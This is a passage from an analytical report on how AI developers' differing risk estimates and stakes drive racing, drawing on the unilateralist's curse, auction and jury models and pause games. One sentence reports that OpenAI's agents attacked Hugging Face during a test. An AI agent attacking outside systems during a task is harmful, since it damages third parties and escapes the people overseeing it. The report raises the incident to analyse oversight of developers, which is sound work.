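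A series of steps gives people a chance to learn, because an optimist whose early models cause visible damage can revise its estimate and slow down before the later ones. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse is milder when agents can undo a step, but warn that the bad consequences may arrive before anyone notices the problem. A series therefore offers more protection than a single act only if smaller failures give a clear sign of danger before a catastrophe.

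Developers also choose how fast to take the steps. Suppose the five developers would ideally leave 4, 8, 9, 12 and 18 months between one generation of models and the next. If the developer that prefers four months already has the most capable models and can keep up that pace, a new generation appears every four months whatever the other four do, even though the median preference is nine. The fastest developer at the frontier sets the pace, just as the highest estimate decides the one-off case.

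Its rivals then have to choose whether to match it. In the model, the pessimists hold back and one optimist causes the whole effect. In a commercial race, the pessimists may speed up too, because a company that slows down risks falling behind, as Axios described the dilemma in September 2026. If the other four also move to a four-month cycle, every developer works at a pace that only one of them thinks wise. Musk has described a decision of this kind. In remarks quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, he said that he had been "dragging my feet" on AI and humanoid robots, for fear of making *Terminator* real, until he concluded that it was "happening whether I do it or not". The website, which is critical of the AI race, doesn't regard his reasoning as representative of most AI companies.

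A developer that wrongly believes an optimistic rival is pressing ahead may even act as it would if the belief were true. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, told his colleagues and, according to Bostrom and colleagues, triggered Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the American-led Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

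### Who is able to act

Every agent in the model is equally able to take the step, but only a few companies can train a frontier AI system. N should therefore count the developers with enough chips, money and skilled staff for the training run. There may be far fewer of these than companies that want to do it. Suppose the developer with the 3% estimate in the opening case cannot obtain the chips. The next most optimistic developer puts the risk at 12%, above its threshold of 10%, so nobody starts the run, even though the first developer's estimate is still 3%.

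An optimist that is behind its rivals has less influence for a similar reason. If it trains a model that matches what others built a year ago, it may spread a dangerous capability more widely, but it doesn't create a new one. But a fast developer may catch up. Suppose the leader produces a new generation every eight months, and the optimist starts one and a half generations behind but produces one every four months. In a year the leader advances one and a half generations and the optimist three, so the optimist draws level. Forlini reported that Meta's Muse models have reached the frontier. If so, Zuckerberg's refusal to slow down in September 2026 matters more than it did while Meta was catching up.

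The cost of entry may also fall. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reached frontier-level reasoning with far more efficient training, as evidence that the need for large amounts of money and hardware does not keep competitors out. This is good evidence that a developer with limited resources can sometimes catch up, but weaker evidence that such a developer can stay in front, because a richer rival can use the same efficient methods with more chips.

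Skilled researchers are a different kind of constraint, because they have their own risk estimates. If a company's best staff consider a project too dangerous, an optimistic chief executive may lose some of them, as Anthropic lost Coxon. How much this slows the company depends on how easily it can replace them.

The ability to build advanced AI is probably linked to optimism about it. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some agents are unable to take an action only because they judged it a bad idea and stopped developing the means to do it. People who thought advanced AI too dangerous to build mostly did not found companies to build it. AI developers may therefore be more optimistic than informed people in general, which would raise the chance of a mistake above the figures in the tables.

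### When it matters who acts

In the model, a step has the same value, V*, whoever takes it. AI developers usually think it matters who takes it. One company may be better than another at making its models safe, and the first to build a very powerful system may gain money and influence that the others do not. So a developer can consider a training run harmful in itself and still prefer doing it to letting a rival do it.

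*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 model of such a race, uses the term "unilateralist's curse" for a different effect. In this model, a developer that believes it is safer than its rival becomes more willing to move first as its estimate of the damage from a catastrophe rises, so the most worried developers race hardest. This is nearly the opposite of Bostrom and colleagues' 2016 model, in which the worried agents hold back and the least worried one acts. The two effects need separate names because they call for different remedies. Persuading an optimist that a catastrophe would be worse than it thinks makes it more cautious in the 2016 model, but may make it race harder in the 2025 one. This report uses the term in its original sense.

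Both effects can operate in the same race. An optimist starts a run because it thinks the run is safe, and a pessimist follows because it trusts itself more than it trusts the optimist. The optimist still determines when both start, since the pessimist would have waited if the optimist had. But if the pessimist would have raced anyway because it distrusted some other company, removing the optimist would change little.

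Outside institutions can prevent the most optimistic developer from setting the pace, even when it has the chips and the staff. Armstrong argues that they often do. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, even if competitors would not, because later testing is meant to catch dangerous drugs. He expects the curse to matter most for rare extreme disasters, in poorly regulated fields and with new technologies, and he wrote in 2016 that future AI would combine all three.

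AI companies test models before release, which resembles the later stages in Armstrong's drug example. But the company that made the model usually decides whether it passes, so the same optimistic judgement may apply at both stages. Testing before release also doesn't prevent harm that occurs earlier. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so an independent check on releases alone would have come too late to prevent the attack.

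## What an optimist should conclude from the restraint of others

In the basic model, the developer at 3% considers only its own estimate. But its choice matters only if the other four hold back, since otherwise someone else carries out the run anyway. A rational developer would therefore estimate the run's value assuming that four capable rivals have examined it and declined. In that case, its initial estimate of the value is the highest of the five, and probably too high.

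A developer can make this correction without learning what the others decided. Bostrom and colleagues take the idea from auction theory. A rational bidder knows it will win only if it values the prize more than every rival does, so it bids less than its first estimate, which economists call bid shading.

### How far to raise the cut-off

Bostrom and colleagues calculate the size of the correction for a simple case in which the true values of possible steps and the errors in each agent's estimate both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If only one agent can take the step, it should act on any estimate above 0. If two agents can take it, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, only on one above 1. These cut-offs give the group the best expected result, provided that every agent uses them.

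If four agents each act on any estimate above zero, at least one of them takes a step worth −1 half the time. With a cut-off of 1, an agent makes this mistake only if its error exceeds +2, and the chance that at least one of the four does so falls to 9%. But all four then miss a step worth +1 about 6% of the time, which almost never happens with a cut-off of zero.

The developer at 3% values the run at +0.7. That is high enough to go ahead if only one other developer could do the run, but too low if three others could. But the model doesn't fit the opening case exactly. The cut-off for five agents is above 1, and with b = 1 no run can be worth more than +1, so a developer that applied the model literally would hold back even if it saw no risk. The direction of the correction is therefore more reliable than its exact size.

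### The argument with two signals

*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* analyzes a simpler version, in which a step is equally likely to be good or bad before anyone assesses it. Each developer's assessment is right 75% of the time, independently of the others'. Taking a bad step is as bad as missing a good one, so a developer wants to act if the step is more likely good than bad.

The argument comes from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), which models jury voting. If a conviction requires a unanimous vote, a juror's vote changes the verdict only when all the others vote to convict. A juror who privately leans towards innocence should therefore consider what the others must have noticed, and may rationally vote to convict. A developer that acts alone is like the one juror who blocks a conviction.

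Suppose five developers can take the step and four of them follow their own assessments. The fifth has a favourable assessment, which multiplies the odds that the step is good by 3. If the other four have abstained, their assessments were all unfavourable, and each divides the odds by 3. Starting from even odds, the odds become 3 to 81, or 1 to 27. The step has a 1 in 28 chance of being good, so the fifth developer should hold back despite its favourable assessment.

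If all five developers reason this way, none of them ever acts. Their abstention then carries no information, because they would have abstained whatever their assessments showed. A developer with a favourable assessment should therefore return to its estimate of a 75% chance that the step is good, and act. So neither "always abstain" nor "always follow your own assessment" is an equilibrium.

A stable solution that treats all developers alike lies between the two. Each developer abstains after an unfavourable assessment and acts on a favourable one with some probability x. The value of x has to leave a developer with a favourable assessment exactly undecided when it supposes that the others have abstained. For n developers this means

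0.75(1 − 0.75x)^(n−1) = 0.25(1 − 0.25x)^(n−1).

The left side is proportional to the chance that the step is good and no other developer acts, and the right side to the chance that it is bad and no other developer acts. With five developers, x, the chance that each acts on a favourable assessment, is about 43%. With 15, it is about 15%.

### Rational developers still make mistakes

The table compares naive developers, who always follow their own assessments, with rational ones who use the mixed strategy.

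| Developers | Bad step taken (naive) | Bad step taken (rational) | Good step missed (naive) | Good step missed (rational) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 76% | 43% | 0.1% | 14% |
| 15 | 99% | 43% | About 0% | 18% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 42% | 0% | 19% |

The claim that a harmful step becomes almost certain as the number of agents grows thus applies only to naive agents. Bostrom and colleagues limit their result to cases where each agent "acts on her own personal judgment". For rational agents, the chance of a harmful step levels off, at 42% in this example.

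Averaged over good and bad steps, five rational developers are still wrong 29% of the time, compared with 25% for one developer deciding alone and 10% for a majority vote among the five. They also miss more good steps as their number grows. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found the same effect in juries, where a unanimity rule can make a larger jury more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that if identical agents cannot communicate, the best strategy they can all share is an equilibrium, so no agent can improve the result by changing only its own behaviour. He also noted that the agents might do better if they took different roles. In the example, if one developer follows its assessment and the other four always abstain, the error rate falls from 29% to 25%.

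Armstrong's proof also shows a weakness in the mixed strategy. A developer that should act on 43% of its favourable assessments could act on all of them without changing the expected result, as long as the others kept to 43%. It therefore has no incentive to keep to 43% itself, and if all five began acting on every favourable assessment, they would be naive again. If one developer always abstains while the other four remain naive, the chance of a bad step falls only from 76% to 68%.

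The tradeoff changes when a catastrophe is much worse than a missed opportunity. With the 10% risk threshold of the opening case, a developer needs to be 90% sure that a step is good. Suppose each developer's assessments are 95% accurate. Five naive developers then take a bad step 23% of the time, and five rational ones only 5% of the time, but the rational ones miss 37% of good steps. Someone who thinks that delay causes many deaths could reasonably object to missing that many.

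### Whether AI developers can learn from one another's restraint

An optimist can learn from its rivals' restraint only if they held back because they judged the step harmful. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which that motive was doubtful. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced the mechanism together and published it. They believed that secrecy fuelled the Cold War by letting a security elite determine nuclear policy without public scrutiny. On that view, the four governments kept the secret because it served the people in charge, so their silence was little evidence that publication would do harm.

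With frontier AI, the more basic difficulty is that rivals often haven't held back. A developer that expects others to do the run anyway, as Musk came to expect with AI and robots, doesn't think its own choice is decisive. To apply the correction, it has to imagine that its choice is decisive, which it considers unrealistic. It also can't take its rivals' activity as a sign that they think the risk is low, because a worried developer may continue only to keep up.

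In the two-signal model, a developer's decision to go ahead is weak evidence of a favourable assessment when developers are racing. Suppose a developer with an unfavourable assessment still goes ahead 90% of the time, for competitive reasons, and one with a favourable assessment always does. An optimist that starts at 75% confidence and sees four rivals go ahead should raise its confidence only to 79%. If one of the four stops instead, its confidence should fall to 54%. A halt is rare in such a race, but it is good evidence of an unfavourable assessment if the developer had the means to continue and no other reason to stop.

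The restraint of other developers is a weaker warning if their assessments share the same errors. If the four developers that abstained all relied on the same test, their restraint counts as one unfavourable assessment instead of four, and the optimist's chance of being right rises from 1 in 28 to 50%. An optimist should therefore check whether its rivals reached their conclusions independently before treating their number as decisive.

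An optimistic developer may also believe that it knows more than its rivals. This is sometimes true, since a developer can examine its own unreleased model in ways its rivals cannot. But the advantage has to be large to outweigh several independent judgements. If the optimist's assessment is 95% accurate and those of four abstaining rivals are each 75% accurate, the chance that the step is good is only 19%. The optimist would need an accuracy of almost 99% to reach even odds. An overconfident developer would also claim to know more, so the claim needs support that others can check.

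Different priors complicate the inference in another way. Suppose a rival initially thought the step had only a 10% chance of being good. Even a favourable assessment would raise this only to 25%, so the rival would abstain whatever it found, and the optimist could learn nothing about its evidence from its abstention. An optimist can use this to attribute every worried rival's abstention to a pessimistic prior. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out, however, that dropping the assumption of a common prior doesn't fully restore the case for acting on one's own judgement. If the optimist started at 90% and the four abstentions did reflect unfavourable assessments, its confidence should still fall to 25%.

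Communication also affects how much an optimist should infer from others' restraint. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds limited discussion, or the possibility of a mistrial, to the jury model and finds conditions in which jurors can rationally vote according to their own information after all. AI developers talk about risk in public. An optimist that has already heard its rivals' reasons and adjusted its estimate shouldn't count their restraint again as new evidence. The original correction still applies if it heard the reasons but didn't adjust.

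Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can carry out the full calculation. It requires each agent to know how many others could act, how accurate they are, whether their errors are independent and whether they are making the same correction. A developer could still apply a rougher rule by demanding a wider margin of safety when several capable rivals have declined to take the same step.

### Evidence on how people and firms behave

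Experiments suggest that people can follow part of this reasoning. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people made jury-like decisions. Under a unanimity rule, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. Their theory predicted the groups' decisions less well.

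The best field evidence comes from the oil industry. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) studied US government auctions of offshore oil and gas leases from 1954 to 1970. Before bidding, companies could survey a tract with seismic equipment but could not drill it, and they often interpreted similar data differently. The researchers used production records up to 1991 to estimate what each tract had been worth.

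The tracts that companies won were worth less on average than all the tracts on which they had bid the same amount. This gap measures how much winning should lower a company's estimate of a tract's value. It averaged $2.73 million on tracts with up to six potential large bidders and $6.13 million on those with more, in 1982 dollars. Yet the companies' average profits did not differ significantly between the two groups, which suggests that they allowed for the greater danger of overpaying when they had more rivals. The data also contradicted a model in which companies ignored what they could infer from winning.

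The correction was not perfect. On the less contested tracts, companies that made large bids tended to overestimate the tracts' value. Texaco did worst, and its bids at every level exceeded the average value of the tracts. In Hendricks and colleagues' earlier work on tracts beside known deposits, the owners of the neighbouring leases had better information than other bidders. Their advantage had an identifiable source. It is harder to identify such a source for an AI developer that claims to understand the risks better than its rivals.

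Thaler had been less confident in 1988, when he reviewed experiments and field studies suggesting that the winner's curse might be common. He treated this as an empirical question because the best bid is hard to calculate. More rivals make the curse worse, which is a reason to bid lower, but a company also has to bid higher to beat them. Companies can also be too cautious. Hendricks, Porter and Tan show that fear of the winner's curse can keep bidders out of an auction, which is similar to missing a good step.

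Oil companies could learn from experience more easily than AI developers can. They bid on many tracts, had five years to explore each lease, and found oil or gas in about half of the tracts they drilled. AI developers have no comparable record to check their estimates against. One exception also matters more among AI developers. Texaco's overbidding did not stop most other large companies from bidding sensibly, but a single AI developer that fails to make the correction can start a run that all its rivals have rightly declined.

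## Telling different beliefs apart from different stakes

A developer that starts a training run its rivals have declined may agree with them about the danger but have more to gain. This is the main alternative to disagreement as an explanation for the race. The profits and influence from advanced AI may go mostly to whoever builds it first, while everyone shares the harm of a catastrophe. Companies would then race even if they all had the same estimate of the risk.

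Under the threshold formula, b/(b + L), developers with the same risk estimate can act differently if their stakes differ. If two developers both put the risk of a run at 7% and have L = 9, the one with b = 1 has a threshold of 10% and goes ahead, while the one with b = 0.5 has a threshold of 5.3% and stops. An outsider who saw only these decisions might wrongly conclude that the developer that went ahead had estimated a lower risk.

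A single decision cannot show whether a developer went ahead because of its beliefs or its stakes. A developer goes ahead when the odds of catastrophe, r/(1 − r), are below b/L, so doubling its gain has the same effect as halving the odds. The developer that went ahead at 7% would have stopped if its estimate had been above 10% or if its gain had been below about 0.68, so both its belief and its stakes were necessary. They still call for different remedies, because evidence of danger can raise r, while changing who receives the profits can lower b.

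A developer can have large stakes in success without being greedy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that we should treat the developers as basically rational actors who believe that winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, amounts to deciding the fate of humanity. Someone who believes this has a very large b even if they plan to give all the money away. Their b then depends partly on a belief about what success would bring, rather than about how likely a catastrophe is.

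### Racing without disagreement

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed how teams can race into danger even when they agree completely about the risk. In their model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, and every team knows these probabilities.

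If the winning team's AI works, that team gets a payoff of 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A disaster gives every team 0. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth es more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is εes/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

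s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster for μ = 2, calculated from the formulas in the report.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

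More teams usually mean more danger, but they can mean less when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge about capability makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. The teams in the model already know exactly how their precautions affect the risk, so the result is not a reason to withhold evidence of danger. However, a developer that publishes its safety tests may also reveal how capable its models are.

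If e = 0, every team takes full precautions, however many teams there are. Five charities that didn't care who built the AI would therefore be perfectly safe in this model, but in Bostrom and colleagues' model of the unilateralist's curse, one of them might still start a harmful run by mistake. Each model leaves out the cause that the other includes, so neither can show which matters more among real developers.

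An experiment gives some support to the idea that people race even when they know the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development and move one step, or choose unsafe development, move one and a half steps and get a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

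Players often chose unsafe development even when the maximum was 90%. The 60% and 90% groups didn't differ significantly in the planned comparison, and players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so. The evidence that being ahead made them more careful was weaker, and depended on whether the analysis accounted for their first move. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when their choices endanger everyone.

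### Warning of catastrophe while building

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers an explanation of why sincere, rational leaders might build a technology they warn could be catastrophic. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

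Dziuda explains why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival's project carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If another firm joins, the risk rises to 22%, and the newcomer has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1. With L = 9, staying out is worth −0.2 × 9, or −1.8. Joining is worth 0.78 × 0.5 − 0.22 × 9, or about −1.6, so the firm joins. Yet even a firm that was certain to win would expect 0.78 − 1.98, or −1.2, so it would prefer that nobody built the system.

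The head of such a firm could sincerely warn of catastrophe, ask for rules that slow everyone down, and keep building. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may have reasons besides public spirit to call for industry-wide rules, because common limits relieve each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. But the model doesn't show that any particular leader is in this position. A leader who privately saw little danger might say the same things for publicity.

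Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two private incentives that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues combine. Gan considers three labs that all agree that developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from a hypothetical scenario. Each lab wants to win a commercial prize, and each counts only a third of the danger its own research adds. The risk is 75% when they race, but it would be 6% if a common rule set the pace that was best for the three labs together.

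Gan then removes one incentive at a time. If speed no longer affects who wins the prize, the risk falls to 12%, a drop 91% as large as the one under the common rule. If instead each lab counts all the danger it adds but still competes for the prize, the risk falls only to 33%, which attributes 39% of the gap between racing and the common rule to the contest for the prize. The contest's share depends on which incentive is removed first because the incentives reinforce each other. A lab that ignores most of the harm it causes will take larger risks for the same prize.

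Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would put half of their computing power into making their models more capable, so these figures are not evidence that real companies race for the prize. They only show how strong the contest would have to be for labs that believed in a 75% risk to race that fast. In Gan's model, labs that all put the risk below about 12% would race at least that fast without any contest, because they are impatient and don't count the harm to others. An outside observer could therefore explain the same speed by a high risk estimate and a valuable prize, or by a low estimate without a prize.

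### How stakes can shape beliefs

The analysis so far treats beliefs and stakes as separate, but a developer with a lot to gain may come to believe that the risk is low through motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. Suppose the developer that puts the risk at 12%, above its threshold of 10%, receives two equally strong test reports. One triples the odds of catastrophe and the other divides them by three, so together they should leave its estimate at 12%. If the developer looks harder for flaws in the alarming report and gives it only half its proper weight (multiplying the odds by √3 instead of 3), its estimate falls to about 7% and it goes ahead, sincerely believing that the risk is below its threshold.

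Motivated reasoning would make the unilateralist's curse worse. In the basic model, chance determines which developer underestimates the risk most. If hopes of gain affect estimates, the developer with the most to gain is also the most likely to underestimate the risk. Its large benefit b raises the level of risk it will accept and also lowers its risk estimate r. Further evidence may not correct the estimate, because the developer can discount that evidence too.

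Amodei's published figure doesn't fit a simple version of this account. It rose from 10% or 20% in 2023 to 25% in 2025, while his company grew. If his stake had been steadily lowering his estimate, we would expect the figure to have fallen. But this is weak evidence about his private judgement, because the two figures describe loosely defined events and a public warning may serve a company's interests. It also doesn't show what he would have believed if he had never founded an AI company.

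A company's outlook can also change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose ten researchers put the risk at 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 50%, an average of 14.8%. If the three most worried resign, the average falls to 6.9%. The same selection can happen when people decide whether to found or join a company. *The Race to AGI*, written by the campaign group ControlAI to argue against the race, describes the companies as largely "utopists" who expect AGI to bring about their ideal world. That would explain why optimists gather in these companies, but the description comes from an opponent and isn't independent evidence that they do.

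In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi counts 1,224 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* from the leading companies, and concludes that many employees are terrified of what may follow once AI speeds up AI research. The count doesn't show what proportion of the workforce agrees, but it does suggest that selection hasn't removed the worried employees. Some companies may even attract worried people by promising to take safety seriously.

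How worried people are also doesn't determine whether they leave. Axios reported that when Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed, saying he believed Anthropic was trying its best. They seem to have disagreed more about Anthropic's conduct than about whether AI might kill everyone. If such cases are common, resignations are weaker evidence of differences in r than they appear to be.

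Researchers could distinguish motivated reasoning from self-selection by asking the same people for their estimates of catastrophic risk over several years. If a stake in a company changes beliefs, people's estimates should fall after they join and perhaps rise after they leave. If selection is the cause, future employees should already be more optimistic when they apply, and those who later resign should already be more worried than their colleagues. The surveys would have to define the event and the period precisely. They would also have to be confidential, since employees might otherwise give the answer their employer preferred.

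### What would tell the explanations apart

Developers' behavior under an enforced rule that binds all their rivals equally would be the most informative evidence. A developer that had raced only for fear of falling behind should accept a strict limit, while one that thinks the danger is small would still want to go faster, because it would see the delay as a loss with little benefit. In Gan's model, a racing lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay removes at least 33 times as much danger as the labs would require under a common rule. If developers kept pressing for a faster pace after such a rule took effect, fear of domestic rivals could not explain it, though fear of foreign ones might.

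Support for a rule that doesn't yet exist is weaker evidence. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Both answers fit a leader who sees serious danger but won't stop alone. But neither man gave anything up by answering this way, and by November Amodei considered a full pause undesirable as well as infeasible. Opposition is just as hard to interpret, since a company that is behind may reject a common limit because the limit would preserve its rivals' lead, and critics argue that safety rules favour incumbents.

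An observer could also watch how developers react when a new rival reaches the frontier. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and in most cases in the Armstrong model, existing developers take less care. In the basic model of the curse, they judge each step as before, and the danger rises only because one more developer might make a mistake. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. If a company rushed its tests only when a competitor was about to release a model, competition would be the likely cause. If its tests were just as brief when it had a long lead, a low risk estimate would be a better explanation.

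Restraint can also give a misleading picture of what a company believes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can make firms deploy AI too early, but also that some may delay to learn from their rivals' experiments. A company that holds back may therefore be waiting for its rivals to take the risk of discovering the dangers, even if its risk estimate is no higher than theirs.

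Another test would be to change the prize but leave the evidence alone. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extend the Armstrong model with a pledge by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If the developers pledge half and value the donations as highly as their own winnings, their enmity halves. For five teams that know everyone's capabilities, the table above shows the risk falling from 67% to 45%. A developer that went ahead because it saw little danger would have no such reason to slow down, since neither its risk estimate nor the value it places on success would change.

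## How disagreement removes a pause that a shared estimate would support

A pledge to share profits changes developers' stakes but not their beliefs. The reverse case, where developers have equal stakes and different beliefs, shows how disagreement affects a joint pause.

Suppose two developers each choose whether to pause or race, and both know the payoffs, which are invented for this example. If both pause, each gets 4. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 5. If there is a catastrophe, each gets −50 instead. The probability of catastrophe is zero if both pause, r if one races, and 1.5r if both race.

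A developer that races alone gets 10 with probability 1 − r and −50 with probability r, so it expects 10(1 − r) − 50r, or 10 − 60r. The same calculation gives the other expected payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 4 | 1 − 51r |
| Developer races | 10 − 60r | 5 − 82.5r |

Each developer has two risk thresholds below which racing is better, one for each choice its rival can make. If the rival pauses, racing is better when 10 − 60r is more than 4, which is true when r is below 10%. If the rival races, racing is better when 5 − 82.5r is more than 1 − 51r, which is true when r is below 4/31.5, or about 12.7%.

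If both developers share an estimate below 10%, racing is dominant, so both race. Between 10% and 12.7%, they are in a coordination game with two equilibria, a joint pause and a joint race. Above 12.7%, pausing is dominant, so both pause. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same three zones in a race that unfolds over time.

Axios called the AI companies' position in July 2026 a "classic prisoner's dilemma", a game in which each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a race. In this example, that is true only if they estimate the risk at between about 1.2% and 10%. Below 1.2%, both developers prefer the race to a joint pause. Above 10%, a developer no longer wants to race while its rival pauses. So whether the companies face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous they think the technology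 is, and they disagree about that.

### One optimist is enough

Now suppose the first developer puts r at 8% and the second at 12.5%. Each knows the other's estimate but keeps its own, perhaps because they started from different priors. The table shows what a developer expects at these estimates, at their average and at 20%.

| Risk estimate | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
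|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4 | 5.2 | −3.1 | −1.6 |
| 10.25% | 4 | 3.9 | −4.2 | −3.5 |
| 12.5% | 4 | 2.5 | −5.4 | −5.3 |
| 20% | 4 | −2 | −9.2 | −11.5 |

The developer that estimates the risk at 8% races whatever its rival does. The developer that estimates it at 12.5% would pause if its rival did, since it would expect 4 from pausing and 2.5 from racing. But it knows that its rival will race, in which case it expects −5.3 from racing and −5.4 from pausing, so it races too. If both had held the average estimate of 10.25%, a joint pause would have been an equilibrium.

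Both developers expect a worse outcome from a joint race than from a joint pause. Even the optimist expects −1.6 from the race and 4 from the pause. It races anyway because it expects more than 4 if it races while its rival pauses, and less than −1.6 if it pauses while its rival races. The optimist faces a prisoner's dilemma and the pessimist a coordination game, so an assurance that the rival will pause would persuade only the pessimist to pause.

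In the basic model of the unilateralist's curse, the optimist acts and the others hold back. Here the optimist also draws in a developer that favoured a pause. In this example the pessimist prefers racing by less than 0.1, so a small change in the numbers could reverse its preference. With estimates of 9.5% and 11%, which have the same average as those in the example, the pessimist prefers racing by about 0.5 once it knows that the optimist will race.

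If the pessimist is more worried, with an estimate of 20%, it expects −9.2 from pausing while its rival races and −11.5 from racing too, so it pauses. The optimist, at 8%, races alone and expects 5.2. If both had held their average estimate of 14%, both would have paused without needing assurance that the other would. Disagreement here prevents a joint pause that a shared estimate would have guaranteed, whereas the shared estimate of 10.25% only made one possible.

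Developers who pooled their evidence might not settle on the average of their estimates. If the optimist at 8% had the better evidence and the pair settled on 9%, racing would still be the dominant strategy for both.

Disagreement can also reduce the danger. If both developers put the risk at 9%, both race. If the first estimates 5% and the second 13%, the average is the same, but the second pauses and only the first races. If the true value of r is 9%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 13.5% to 9%. With estimates of 11% and 13%, both pause, because the second pauses whatever the first does, and the first prefers to pause once it knows this. With a shared estimate of 12%, they might have raced.

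A joint pause therefore depends on the lower of the two estimates. If it is below 10%, the developer who holds it races and the pause fails, however worried the other is. As in the basic model of the curse, more developers make a very low estimate more likely. Suppose estimates are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of 12% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The chance that at least one is below 10%, which would break a joint pause, is 17% with two developers, 38% with five and 62% with ten.

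The 10% figure depends on the prize for racing alone. If that prize were 7 instead of 10, the lower threshold would fall to 5.3%, and the developers who put the risk at 8% and 12.5% would both be willing to pause if the other did, without either changing its estimate.

The upper threshold depends on how much danger the second racer adds. In this example, it raises the danger by half. If it raised the danger by only a quarter, a developer would race alongside a racing rival at any estimate below about 22.5%, so the pessimist at 20% would race too. If it added no danger, a developer would join the race at any estimate short of certainty. If it raised the danger by more than about 65%, the coordination zone would disappear. The exact width of the zone is therefore not a prediction about AI companies. The lowest estimate matters more generally, because a joint pause is an equilibrium only if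 no developer wants to leave it.

### When each developer doubts the other

So far each developer has known what the other will do. Suppose instead that it gives its rival a probability q of racing. If the rival pauses, racing costs the developer 60r − 6 compared with pausing. If the rival races, racing gains it 4 − 31.5r. In the coordination zone, the developer therefore races when q is greater than

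(60r − 6)/(28.5r − 2).

At r = 10.5% this is 0.3/0.9925, or about 30%. The table gives the result for other estimates.

| Risk estimate | Races if the rival's chance of racing exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10.1% | 7% |
| 10.5% | 30% |
| 11% | 53% |
| 11.5% | 70% |
| 12% | 85% |
| 12.5% | 96% |

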